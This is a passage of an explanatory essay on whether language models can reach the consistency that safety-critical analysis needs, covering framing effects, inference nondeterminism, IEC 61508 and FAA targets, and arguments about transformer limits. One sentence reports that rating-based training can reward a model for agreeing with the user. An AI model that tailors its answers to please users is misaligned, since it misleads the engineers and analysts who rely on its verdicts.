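# Whether general-purpose language models can be consistent enough for safety-critical analysis

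## Consistency, framing and the demands of safety-critical work

A general-purpose language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its developers train it on such a broad range of writing that people can use it for almost any task they can describe in words. Engineers can use one to look for hazards in a design, doctors to compare treatments, and inspectors to check a procedure against a rule. Some of this work is safety-critical, which means a wrong result can kill or injure people or cause serious damage.

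A safety-critical analysis should reach the same conclusion whenever the relevant facts are the same. For example, the verdict on a plant's valves should not depend on whether a test result is written as "60% passed" or "40% failed". People disagree about whether language models can meet this standard. Some think the models' design rules it out, while others think training can make them consistent enough. A third group would rely on the checks and procedures around the model to provide the consistency. Others argue that human experts are inconsistent too, and that models already apply rules more consistently than experts do.

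### What consistency requires

Analytical consistency means applying the same principle to the same relevant facts with the same result, across wordings, contexts and repeated runs. Writers on language models often use the word more loosely. *Taxonomy of LLM Consistency Issues*, a survey of the field, covers seven families of problem under it, from invented facts to unreliable benchmarks. Safety analysis needs something narrower, with three parts:

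- **Repeatability.** The same input, submitted again, gives the same output. Differences between such outputs are run-to-run variation.
- **Invariance to framing.** A framing is the way a question presents its facts, such as "60% succeed" against "40% fail". Equivalent framings state the same decision-relevant facts, so they should receive the same analysis.
- **Even application across cases.** If a corrosion limit condemns a pipe in one plant, it condemns an equally corroded pipe in another, whoever owns it.

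The best-known demonstration of framing is a study of people. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% chose the first. Another group read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of that group chose the first.

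People can disagree about whether two wordings are equivalent. A reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. An engineer who writes "only 60% passed" probably expected more, and that expectation is some evidence in itself. Researchers have since tested language models for framing effects by rewording requests for advice. In these tests, as in tests on people, they first have to show that the wordings carry the same information.

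The requirement has a compact formal version. Let x stand for the relevant facts, n for the wording and everything else that should not matter, and M(x, n) for the model's output. Because a model may give different answers on different runs, M(x, n) is a probability distribution over conclusions. Invariance to framing then means:

M(x, n) = M(x, n′), for any two wordings n and n′ of the same facts x.

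A program that printed "unsafe" in reply to everything would pass this test. So the definition needs a companion, which uses the idea of a relevant change, a change in the facts that ought to alter the conclusion:

M(x, n) ≠ M(x*, n), whenever x* differs from x by a relevant change.

The inequality is a minimum, since the output should also move in the right direction. Neither the equation nor the inequality guarantees repeatability. A model that returned "safe" on 70% of runs and "unsafe" on 30%, under every wording, would satisfy the equation but be useless to an inspector. Repeatability also requires M(x, n) to put all its weight on one conclusion. Even application across cases depends on how information is divided between x and n. The owner of the pipe, for example, belongs in n and must stay there from one case to the next. The field concerned has to decide where to make that division,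 because no formula can settle it.

### Consistency and accuracy

A model can be consistently wrong. Suppose a pressure vessel has worn below its safe thickness and should be withdrawn from service. If an analyst asks a model about the vessel in six equivalent framings, the model could answer all six times that it can stay in service.

| Combination | Verdicts on the six framings | What it means for the analyst |
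|---|---|---|
| Consistent and accurate | "Withdraw" six times | The analyst can rely on the verdict, however the question is worded |
| Consistent and inaccurate | "Keep in service" six times | Rewording the question reveals nothing; only a check against the facts finds the error |
| Inconsistent, mostly accurate | "Withdraw" five times, "keep in service" once | The average score looks good, but one unlucky wording gives the dangerous answer |
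| Inconsistent, mostly inaccurate | "Withdraw" once, "keep in service" five times | Rewording exposes the problem, and a majority vote picks the wrong verdict |

A perfectly accurate model would also be consistent, at least where each question has one right answer. Below 100%, average accuracy doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Strict accuracy is a harsher measure, the share of cases in which a model answers every equivalent framing correctly. If a model is right 90% of the time on each of six framings, and the errors are independent, its strict accuracy is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

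Independence is a strong assumption. If the errors all fall on the same hard cases, strict accuracy stays at 90%. If no two framings fail on the same case, it drops to 40%. Because 90% accuracy on each framing is compatible with anything in that range, it is a poor measure of consistency unless the framings are also scored together. To reach 99% strict accuracy with six independent framings, a model would need 99.83% accuracy on each.

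### How a language model produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The program cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention lets the numbers for one token draw on those for the tokens before it, so that "failed" after "40% of the valves" acquires a different representation from "failed" after "the marriage". From the last layer the program computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

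p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

T is the temperature. A high temperature spreads the probability over many tokens, and a low one concentrates it on those with the highest scores. At temperature zero, the program takes the highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one until the reply is complete.

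This procedure has no input for the relevant facts apart from the words that state them. "60% succeed" and "40% fail" are different sequences of tokens, so any tendency to treat them alike must come from what the network learned.

Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining adjusts the network until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text. The resulting model continues whatever text it receives, and may well follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good replies, and developers usually add training on ratings of competing replies, which teaches the model to follow directions and be useful. As *Taxonomy of LLM Consistency Issues* notes, ratings can also reward agreement with the user and make the model somewhat less steady on facts, so the attitude that a question's framing conveys may change the answer.

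A conversational model starts answering immediately, while a reasoning model first works through the problem at length. Developers train reasoning models to do this largely by rewarding correct results on problems with checkable answers. The final answer depends partly on the written reasoning, so a model may write down that 60% success is 40% failure before it reaches a verdict. Longer reasoning also creates many more points at which two runs can diverge. Many current products offer both modes in one model, with a setting for the amount of reasoning.

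### Why the same input can give different outputs

Most commercial services can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero, a setting that removes random sampling. This happens because computers store numbers with a limited count of significant digits and round after each step, so a sum depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1.

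*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, attributes variation in a model's answers to the same prompt to changes in server load. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. To keep the whole processor occupied, the routines for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Other users' requests therefore alter the order of additions behind an analyst's answer. The change in the scores is tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied it can change which one is chosen, and everything after that point builds on a different text. The paper rejects engineers' common explanation, which was that parallel processors add partial results in whatever order they finish. Repeating one matrix multiplication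 on the same data gives results identical to the last bit, even on a parallel processor.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by submitting the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It collected 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. When the lab replaced the three routines with batch-invariant versions, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

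The repair slows the model down. In the lab's trial on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with the same approach in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Over 50 trials, SGLang's ordinary mode produced as many as 18 different outputs on one test, while its deterministic mode produced only one output on each test.

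SGLang can also fix the random seed, so that runs repeat exactly even above temperature zero. This gives an analyst only limited assurance. If a model's probabilities favour "safe" by 70 to 30, a fixed seed repeats one draw from that distribution, and another seed may return the other verdict. Runs also repeat only on a given installation, because a different processor or software version may change the result of the same calculation, as Thinking Machines Lab notes.

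Run-to-run variation is an engineering fault with a known fix, but the fix doesn't address framing. In the notation above, batch-invariant computation makes M(x, n) a fixed output for each exact string of text. It doesn't constrain how M(x, n) relates to M(x, n′), because the two wordings are different strings and the computation never compares them. The checksum programs that verify downloaded files are also deterministic, yet changing one letter of the input changes their whole output. A deterministic model could likewise give repeatable but conflicting verdicts on six wordings of the pressure-vessel question. This creates a small hazard, because an analyst who reruns a question a hundred times and always gets the same answer may take the agreement as evidence that the answer is reliable. Determinism does help with testing, because once identical inputs give identical outputs, any difference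 in output between two framings must come from the framings.

### What safety-critical industries require

Aviation, nuclear power and industrial control had established expectations for computers long before language models existed. Equipment should behave the same way each time, its failures should stay within bounds, and there should be numerical targets for how often dangerous failures may occur.

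In safety-critical work, a good average does not make up for wide variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), notes that flight software and reactor protection systems must respond deterministically, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets mandatory response times for digital computers in reactors.

The aviation targets appear in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on large aeroplanes, which grades each failure condition by its worst effect. A major condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition, which may seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, for a catastrophic one, which involves multiple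 deaths and normally the loss of the aircraft. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to each catastrophic condition separately, although it is often described as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An aeroplane with a hundred catastrophic conditions, all at the limit, would face a combined probability of about one in ten million per flight hour.

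The FAA treats these numbers as guidelines. Meeting them provides some of the evidence for approval, but a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. The agency accepts that developers can't test every state of a complex system, so they may instead rely on development assurance, a process of writing down every requirement, checking that the list is complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets it. The process has to be more rigorous when the possible failure is worse.

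In industrial control the reference point is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers the electronic systems that shut down a reactor vessel or stop a train when something goes wrong. Each safety function receives one of four safety integrity levels (SIL). Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a university text, sets out the ranges:

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand (function needed less than once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (function needed more often, or continuously) |
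|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Some secondary sources give per-demand figures for the top row that are ten times too low. The SIL 4 range is 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, but Rabanser and colleagues put its upper limit at 10⁻⁵, and a guidance page from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives 10⁻⁶ as the lowest probability that anyone may claim. Under the standard itself, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the lowest targets that anyone may set for a single system are 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour. According to a note in the standard, these limits represent what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. The nuclear industry has a related standard, IEC 61513.

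A model that is right 90% of the time fails on one question in ten, which falls just short of the weakest level in this table. The comparison is rough because the standard counts only dangerous failures, and some of a model's errors will be on the cautious side. It still shows the scale of improvement needed, since each further level requires a tenfold improvement.

A more awkward problem for language models is that their errors can be systematic. Hardware wears out at random, and engineers can estimate the rate. A systematic fault is in the design and appears whenever the right conditions arise, as when a particular wording triggers an error every time. The IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, so it prescribes how to develop the system. A developer who has met all the requirements may then claim that the system meets the target.

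Those prescriptions suit software that an engineer can read. According to Lundteigen, the 2010 edition, which is still in force, does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions. Her reasons include the lack of an explicit specification, since training data can only imply one, and doubts about predictability, since a safety system must perform as specified every time it is needed. IEC's draft third edition (2025) would allow some AI software. It sorts such software into three classes and applies to Class I and, with additional requirements, Class II, but not to Class III. The draft refers to a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), for details. The 61508 Association expects the finished edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

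Such a change of mind has a precedent. Lundteigen recalls that many safety engineers distrusted programmable controllers when they arrived in the 1980s, because hardwired relays were easier to understand and a software fault could lie hidden for years until an unusual condition triggered it. The first edition of IEC 61508, published in 1998, grew out of the effort to use these controllers safely. The parallel with language models is limited, because a reviewer can follow a controller's program line by line but can't check a language model that way.

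### Advising and acting

How much of this applies to a language model depends on how its output is used. A model may draft a hazard analysis that an engineer reads, checks against the drawings and signs. Or its output may take effect directly, by closing a valve, releasing a dose or clearing an aircraft for flight. In the second case, the model performs the safety function, and the targets above apply to the model and any automatic checks around it.

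When a model only advises, a person can catch its errors, but that person can also fail, so the requirement does not disappear altogether. HSE counts an operator who must act to keep a plant safe as part of the safety system, and typically assumes that such an operator fails one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a rate of one in a hundred may be achievable. The FAA, by contrast, does not currently consider it feasible to assign probabilities to errors by flight crew or maintenance staff.

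The British figures describe people responding to alarms. Reviewing a page of fluent analysis is a different and perhaps harder task, but the arithmetic shows how much a reviewer could add. If a model gives dangerous advice once in a hundred cases and the reviewer misses one bad answer in ten, dangerous advice gets through once in a thousand cases, provided the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the model's. An engineer who framed the question and then reads the answer in the same frame is poorly placed to notice how the framing affected the answer. There is also little independence when the reviewer has no time to go back to the facts, or sees only the cases the model flagged. Under these conditions the model's output takes effect directly in practice, even if the model is officially only an adviser, so the model needs to be as consistent as a system that acts.

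## The case that the transformer design rules out consistency

Safety engineers want consistent behaviour to follow from a system's design, so that they don't have to discover by testing which inputs make it inconsistent. Some critics argue that this is impossible for a transformer. In their view, any consistency it shows comes from its training text, and further training won't turn that into a rule that holds for every wording.

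### The systematicity argument

The argument dates from 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that people's abilities are linked. For example, anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". This property, which they called systematicity, is easy to explain in a system that works with symbols. Such a system represents "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as I(a, b, c), a relation with three places, so it already has everything it needs to represent "Bill introduced Ann to Claire" as I(b, a, c). A neural network can learn to handle both sentences, but it can also learn one without the other, because nothing in its design requires it to represent Ann, Bill and the introduction as separate parts.

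Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the point with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network could store them as a list and behave perfectly, but nothing about a list requires it to have four entries rather than three. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but their challenge concerned the representations inside it. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) also stresses this.

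The design also raises doubts about whether a model will apply a rule the same way in every case. In an ordinary program for checking pipes, the rule takes only a wall thickness and a corrosion limit as inputs, so the owner's name can't affect the result. A transformer receives the name and the thickness in the same sequence of tokens, and attention allows any token to influence the ones after it. Training may teach the network to ignore the name, but the design doesn't guarantee that it will.

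In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that they had met the 1988 challenge. They trained a transformer on many small artificial languages, in which some nonsense words stood for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat the disc before this word three times". Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the resulting model and found that it struggled with rules even slightly outside its training range and behaved unsystematically on many problems within it. It also failed at invariance, because it was sensitive to details that should not matter, such as the choice of arbitrary symbols, though this was a model trained for a single task. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) reports more positive evidence for large language models, finding that a gap with people remains but is smaller than ever.

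Symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's example of a symbolic machine whose program lets it write "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". A pipe-checking program could likewise contain a line that exempts one owner, but it has an advantage over a network because a reviewer can find that line.

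### Stored patterns and executed procedures

A stronger objection is that transformers cannot reliably carry out exact procedures. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) argues this in three steps, beginning with how a network represents numbers.

Training gives each token a starting vector, a list of numbers used in every context where the token occurs. "9.11" occurs as a decimal, a software version and a date. When Zhang gave LLaMA2-7B-chat, an open model from 2023, the words "9.11 is a", it continued with "day" or "tragedy", while "9.9 is a" led to "number" or "decimal". The model's vector for "10" was closer to "1" than to "9". Zhang concludes that such vectors are poorly suited to arithmetic. But later layers revise them using the surrounding words, and "9.11 is a" provides no mathematical context.

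The next step concerns computation, and Zhang's example is 43 × 78. Once the network has read "43 × 78 =", attention can combine the vectors for those tokens into one that amounts to "multiply 43 by 78". In Zhang's account it can't produce the vector for the answer, 3354, because a weighted average of existing vectors contains nothing new. That job falls to the feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each token's vector separately:

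FFN(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where training sets the values of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂.

The graph of such a function is made of flat pieces and the graph of multiplication is curved, so the layer can approximate multiplication over a range but cannot match it at every point. Training rewards the network only for giving "3354" a high probability. According to Zhang, this leads it to store links between questions and answers instead of a procedure. For a product unlike those it has stored, it can only interpolate between the nearest ones.

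Zhang looked for signs of this in LLaMA-2-7B, using ten multiplications and ten additions. The similarity between the network's internal state and its final state rose steadily across the layers, from about 0.07 to 0.48, and the pattern was nearly the same for both operations. Zhang interprets this as the gradual assembly of stored patterns. But a calculation done in stages would also approach its result gradually, so the measurement is consistent with both explanations.

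The theory has gaps too. Attention multiplies vectors by learned matrices before it averages them, so its output isn't confined to combinations of the original vectors. A function made of flat pieces can't equal x × y everywhere, but it can match it at any finite set of points, including all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. Zhang also wrongly places multiplication outside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve and that limits what a transformer can compute in one pass. Standard complexity theory places whole-number multiplication inside TC⁰.

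A single pass does have other limits. Zhang cites a 2024 proof by Peng and colleagues that transformer layers cannot compose functions, such as finding a person's grandparents from a list of parents, once the list includes enough people. Writing out intermediate steps loosens such limits. Zhang also cites a proof by Li and colleagues that with T steps a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can, although some problems need impractically many steps.

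Finally, Zhang argues that next-token training treats an explanation of multiplication and the answer to a multiplication problem as separate texts to predict, and does nothing to connect them. Zhang took 250 arithmetic problems, wrote each as an explanation, a bare equation and a word problem, and compared their vectors in LLaMA2-7B-chat. The explanations formed a separate group, but different kinds of text might well do so anyway, and the distance between groups doesn't show that one has no influence on the other. Only tests of behaviour can show how often models fail to apply what they can explain. Zhang's analysis also excludes models that use tools or reason at length, and leaves to future work whether reasoning models share the constraints.

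### What the impossibility theorems prove

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats a model's answer as the outcome of an auction among parts of the network, such as attention heads, that each hold some knowledge. An ideal auction would have four properties. Each part would do best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others reported. The credits and charges to the parts would sum to zero, which Karpowicz interprets as adding no confidence beyond what the parts supplied. No part with relevant knowledge would lose by participating. The answer would be the best that the pooled knowledge allows.

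The first theorem shows that no auction can have all four properties when the parts contest the same knowledge, meaning roughly that they all hold some relevant fact in common. The proof is short for two parts. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be 1 if a part reveals the fact and 0 if it withholds it. By an established result in economics, truthfulness and the best answer together fix the charges, apart from one free term for each part that can't depend on that part's own report. The charges then sum to zero only if

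h₁(θ₂) + h₂(θ₁) = Ω(θ₁, θ₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the free terms and Ω is the total credit owed. Now take the combination Ω(1,1) − Ω(1,0) − Ω(0,1) + Ω(0,0). On the left-hand side every term cancels, so the result is always 0. If the two parts contest the fact, the right-hand side gives something other than 0, and no choice of h₁ and h₂ can balance the account.

Another theorem covers parts that output probabilities. Suppose two equally weighted parts assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the word that actually comes next, so the combined forecast is 0.5. Under the negative logarithm, the usual penalty in training, the parts have an average loss of 1.20 and the combination has a loss of 0.69. Karpowicz calls the difference excess confidence. It disappears if both parts assign that word the same probability. In a third result, a similar gap appears whenever a transformer adds up the scores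 from its parts, but the size of the gap depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between parts, which doesn't affect the model's output.

Karpowicz notes that the theorems don't prove that an answer must be false, or that every model or query must fail. The first obstruction disappears if some available answer can express the whole relevant truth, or if honesty has to be advantageous only on average rather than in every case. Karpowicz leaves tests of the theorems to later work.

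A simpler limitation for consistency is that none of the four properties concerns wording. A model that gave the same overconfident verdict on all six framings of the pressure-vessel question would violate the balance condition but still be perfectly invariant. The paper's title refers to an impossibility, but the theorems don't show that consistency is impossible.

### Compounding errors

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, bases his objection on the length of the output. A model that writes one token at a time may at any step leave the set of correct answers. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, the errors are independent, and the model can't correct them. The chance that all n steps are right is then

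P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete 1,000 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Raising that to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 steps. SIL 4 requires fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, so a model that takes 1,000 steps per demand would need fewer than one error in ten million steps. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the formula to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves with N discs. At a 5% error rate per move, a model would solve the five-disc puzzle about 20% of the time and the ten-disc puzzle practically never. In a post reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can reduce the error rate but argues that it can't eliminate the problem.

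Miranda (2026) notes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is sound, so the conclusion depends on the assumptions. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) provides evidence against it. In its arithmetic problems, the last digit of an answer doesn't depend on the digits before it, yet models got it right more often when the earlier digits were correct.

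Clustered errors spoil fewer runs than the formula predicts. Suppose a model averages one error per 1,000 steps, but the errors arrive in bursts of ten. About 90% of 1,000-step runs then contain no errors. A run with one error has already failed by this standard, so further errors in it can't lower the success rate. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* nevertheless concludes that the formula overestimates the success rate, because one error makes the next step harder.

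Steps also differ in importance. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate a small number k of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the rest, which the surrounding text largely determines:

P ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. If only 90 steps in 1,000 can go seriously wrong, and each is 99.9% reliable, the whole sequence succeeds 91% of the time. Key steps are probably harder than average, though, and at 99% reliability each, the success rate drops to 40%. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings and haven't fitted it to data. They also point out that when a language model lacks a fact, every attempt tends to fail in the same way.

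The assumption that models can't correct errors looks weakest. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes in its mathematics that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake. But a model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong estimate and then revise it, as a commenter points out in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Suppose that at each step a model has a chance e of going off track and, once off, a chance r of getting back. As the output grows, the chance of being on track settles at r/(r + e), which is about 98% when e is 0.1% and r is 5%. Miranda proposes using a trained language model and a proof checker to test a model with recovery against LeCun's formula, but reports no results yet.

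Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely, because they stay in the text that the model reads. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the failure rate at step t as growing with q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the initial rate and c is the influence of past errors. The paper doesn't estimate c, so it doesn't show whether models repair mistakes faster than they spread them. Either way, compounding can't explain framing effects in short answers, because a model that replies with a single word has almost no chance to compound errors and can still answer "safe" to one wording and "unsafe" to another.

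### Exact rules and long proofs

Two kinds of evidence from 2026 count directly against the claim that transformers can't follow exact rules. One is a small experiment that rules out copying. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At each tick, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and Gray withheld the result for one of them.

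The rule makes this a severe test because changing any single cell flips the result, so the patterns most similar to the missing one all have the opposite answer. Gray proves that several standard methods of predicting from similarity must therefore get the missing pattern wrong. The network's only clue was indirect, since a wrong guess about that pattern spoiled its predictions for later ticks.

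Some of the networks worked out the missing entry. Gray extracted the function from two that did so perfectly and found that it matched the rule. Gray also shows how a single standard transformer block can carry out any rule of this type exactly. This refutes the general claim that a transformer can only interpolate between stored examples.

In the first round of training, only 8 of 80 runs recovered the missing entry. With longer training on the patterns that had failed, 47 of 60 did. Another test used a different rule with wider neighbourhoods and withheld eight of 32 patterns. All ten runs succeeded when the network trained on several ticks at once, and none did when it trained on one. So the same design could learn the rule or miss it, depending on the random starting values and the training method. Gray does not settle when such learning happens in large language models, and accepts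 that transformers often fail on sequences longer than those they trained on.

The evidence from full-scale systems comes from mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square grid of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Aaronson adds that both have versions for Lean, a program that rejects a proof if any step is wrong. Current systems can therefore produce long arguments without error, on a problem whose solution they could not have copied.

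However, a proof shows what a system can achieve at its best, while a safety analyst needs to know how it performs every time. Mathematicians can discard any number of failed attempts and keep the one that passes. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A checker also makes it possible to recover from errors, which LeCun's formula assumes is impossible. Few safety analyses have a checker as decisive as Lean, because someone first has to describe the plant and its hazards in exact statements.

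### From "cannot" to "is not guaranteed to"

The evidence supports the claim that neither the transformer design nor the goal of predicting the next token ensures that training will select a consistent network from the enormous number of possible ones. None of these arguments shows the stronger claim that a transformer couldn't be both invariant to framing and responsive to relevant changes.

How much this matters depends on what a guarantee is for. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain why minds are systematic, and a network that merely happens to behave well doesn't explain that. Eponon and colleagues apply the same standard to today's AI. They compare written reasoning and training on human feedback to the extra assumptions Ptolemy needed to make his Earth-centred astronomy fit the planets' movements. A safety engineer doesn't need consistency to follow from the basic theory and can accept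 an added correction if it works, but does need to know where the correction will stop working. An explanation of why the network is consistent would help the engineer predict its systematic faults. Without one, the engineer has to rely on testing and on checks outside the model.

Some inconsistency would remain under any design, because some questions don't have one answer. Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, gives the example of a scholarship for which one student has better grades and the other has greater financial need. If nobody has said which matters more, any definite choice depends on a criterion that isn't in the question. A small change of wording can then suggest a different criterion and reverse the choice. Venugopal offers this as a conjecture about language models, but a human committee with no stated criterion would have the same difficulty.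 In safety work the remedy is to state the criterion, such as the corrosion limit, along with the facts.

### Changes to the network

If the design doesn't guarantee consistency, developers can change it, most directly by building an invariance into the network. Attention adds up contributions from different tokens, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A transformer registers word order only because its designers add position codes and usually a mask that hides later tokens from earlier ones. Set-LLM, which Beni Egressy and Jan Stühmer introduced in 2025, alters the position codes and the mask so that reordering a set of items, such as the options in a multiple-choice question, can't change the answer. Egressy and Stühmer prove this, and in their experiments the adapted models performed as well as the originals or better.

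Critics ask for this kind of guarantee, but it covers only the order of the options. It depends on specifying every variation in advance, which a designer can do for reorderings of five options but not for rewordings of a hazard report.

Other proposals add a symbolic working memory, in which facts occupy labelled places that rules act on. In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky suggested a version for neural networks that binds each item to its role by multiplying their vectors, as Goodale and Mascarenhas describe. Zhang lists recent hybrids, including OccamLLM, which has a separate unit for arithmetic. In *Symbolic Working Memory Enhances Language Models for Complex Rule Application* (2024), Wang, Wei and colleagues tested a memory outside the network that stores facts and rules in both words and symbols. They report that it helped models apply rules over several steps. Eponon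 and colleagues go further with ReSynth, an untested concept that would separate reasoning, identity and memory into independent modules. All of these designs still need something to translate ordinary language into symbols. If a language model does that, the wording of a report can affect which facts enter the memory.

Karpowicz's theorems suggest a different change, which is to train parts of the network to hold separate knowledge so that they don't compete over the same facts. Karpowicz presents this as a hypothesis for others to test.

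LeCun would give up next-token prediction altogether. In a September 2025 seminar he repeated that such models are "doomed" and recommended his Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts abstract representations instead of words. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports the proposal but no test of its consistency. A related family, energy-based models, gives a single score to a complete answer, so no early token commits the model to a mistake. But turning these scores into probabilities is computationally demanding, because the model must divide by a total over every possible answer. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) argues that nearly all the proposed alternatives move this burden elsewhere without removing it. Scoring whole answers also wouldn't solve the problem of framing, because the score still depends on the question's wording,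 so two equivalent framings could have different best answers.

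## The case that training can make models consistent

A transformer can be consistent but doesn't have to be, so a model's consistency depends on its training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many inconsistencies persist because developers train models on one prompt at a time. Supervised training maximises Σ log P(y | x), where y is a good reply to the prompt x. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of the model's own reply to each prompt. Neither objective has a term that compares replies to different prompts. A model can therefore score well while answering "withdraw" to one wording of the pressure-vessel question and "keep in service" to another, as long as each reply looks sensible on its own.

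Pres and colleagues accept that consistency may also emerge from ordinary training if the examples cover enough cases. They doubt that this will suffice, because developers have already used most of the text that is easy to obtain. They would add the missing comparison instead:

maximise L(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)].

θ stands for the network's weights, L is the ordinary training objective and λ sets how much consistency counts. The function φ is 0 if the two replies are related as they should be and −1 if they aren't. Replies to equivalent framings should be the same, while replies before and after a relevant change should differ in a specified way, so the formula can also penalise a model that overlooks new facts.

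### Where the inconsistency may come from

One suspected cause is imitation. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what the author of a text would write next, and authors disagree. Wording is a clue to the author:

P(y | x) = Σ P(a | x) · P(y | a, x), where the sum runs over types of author a.

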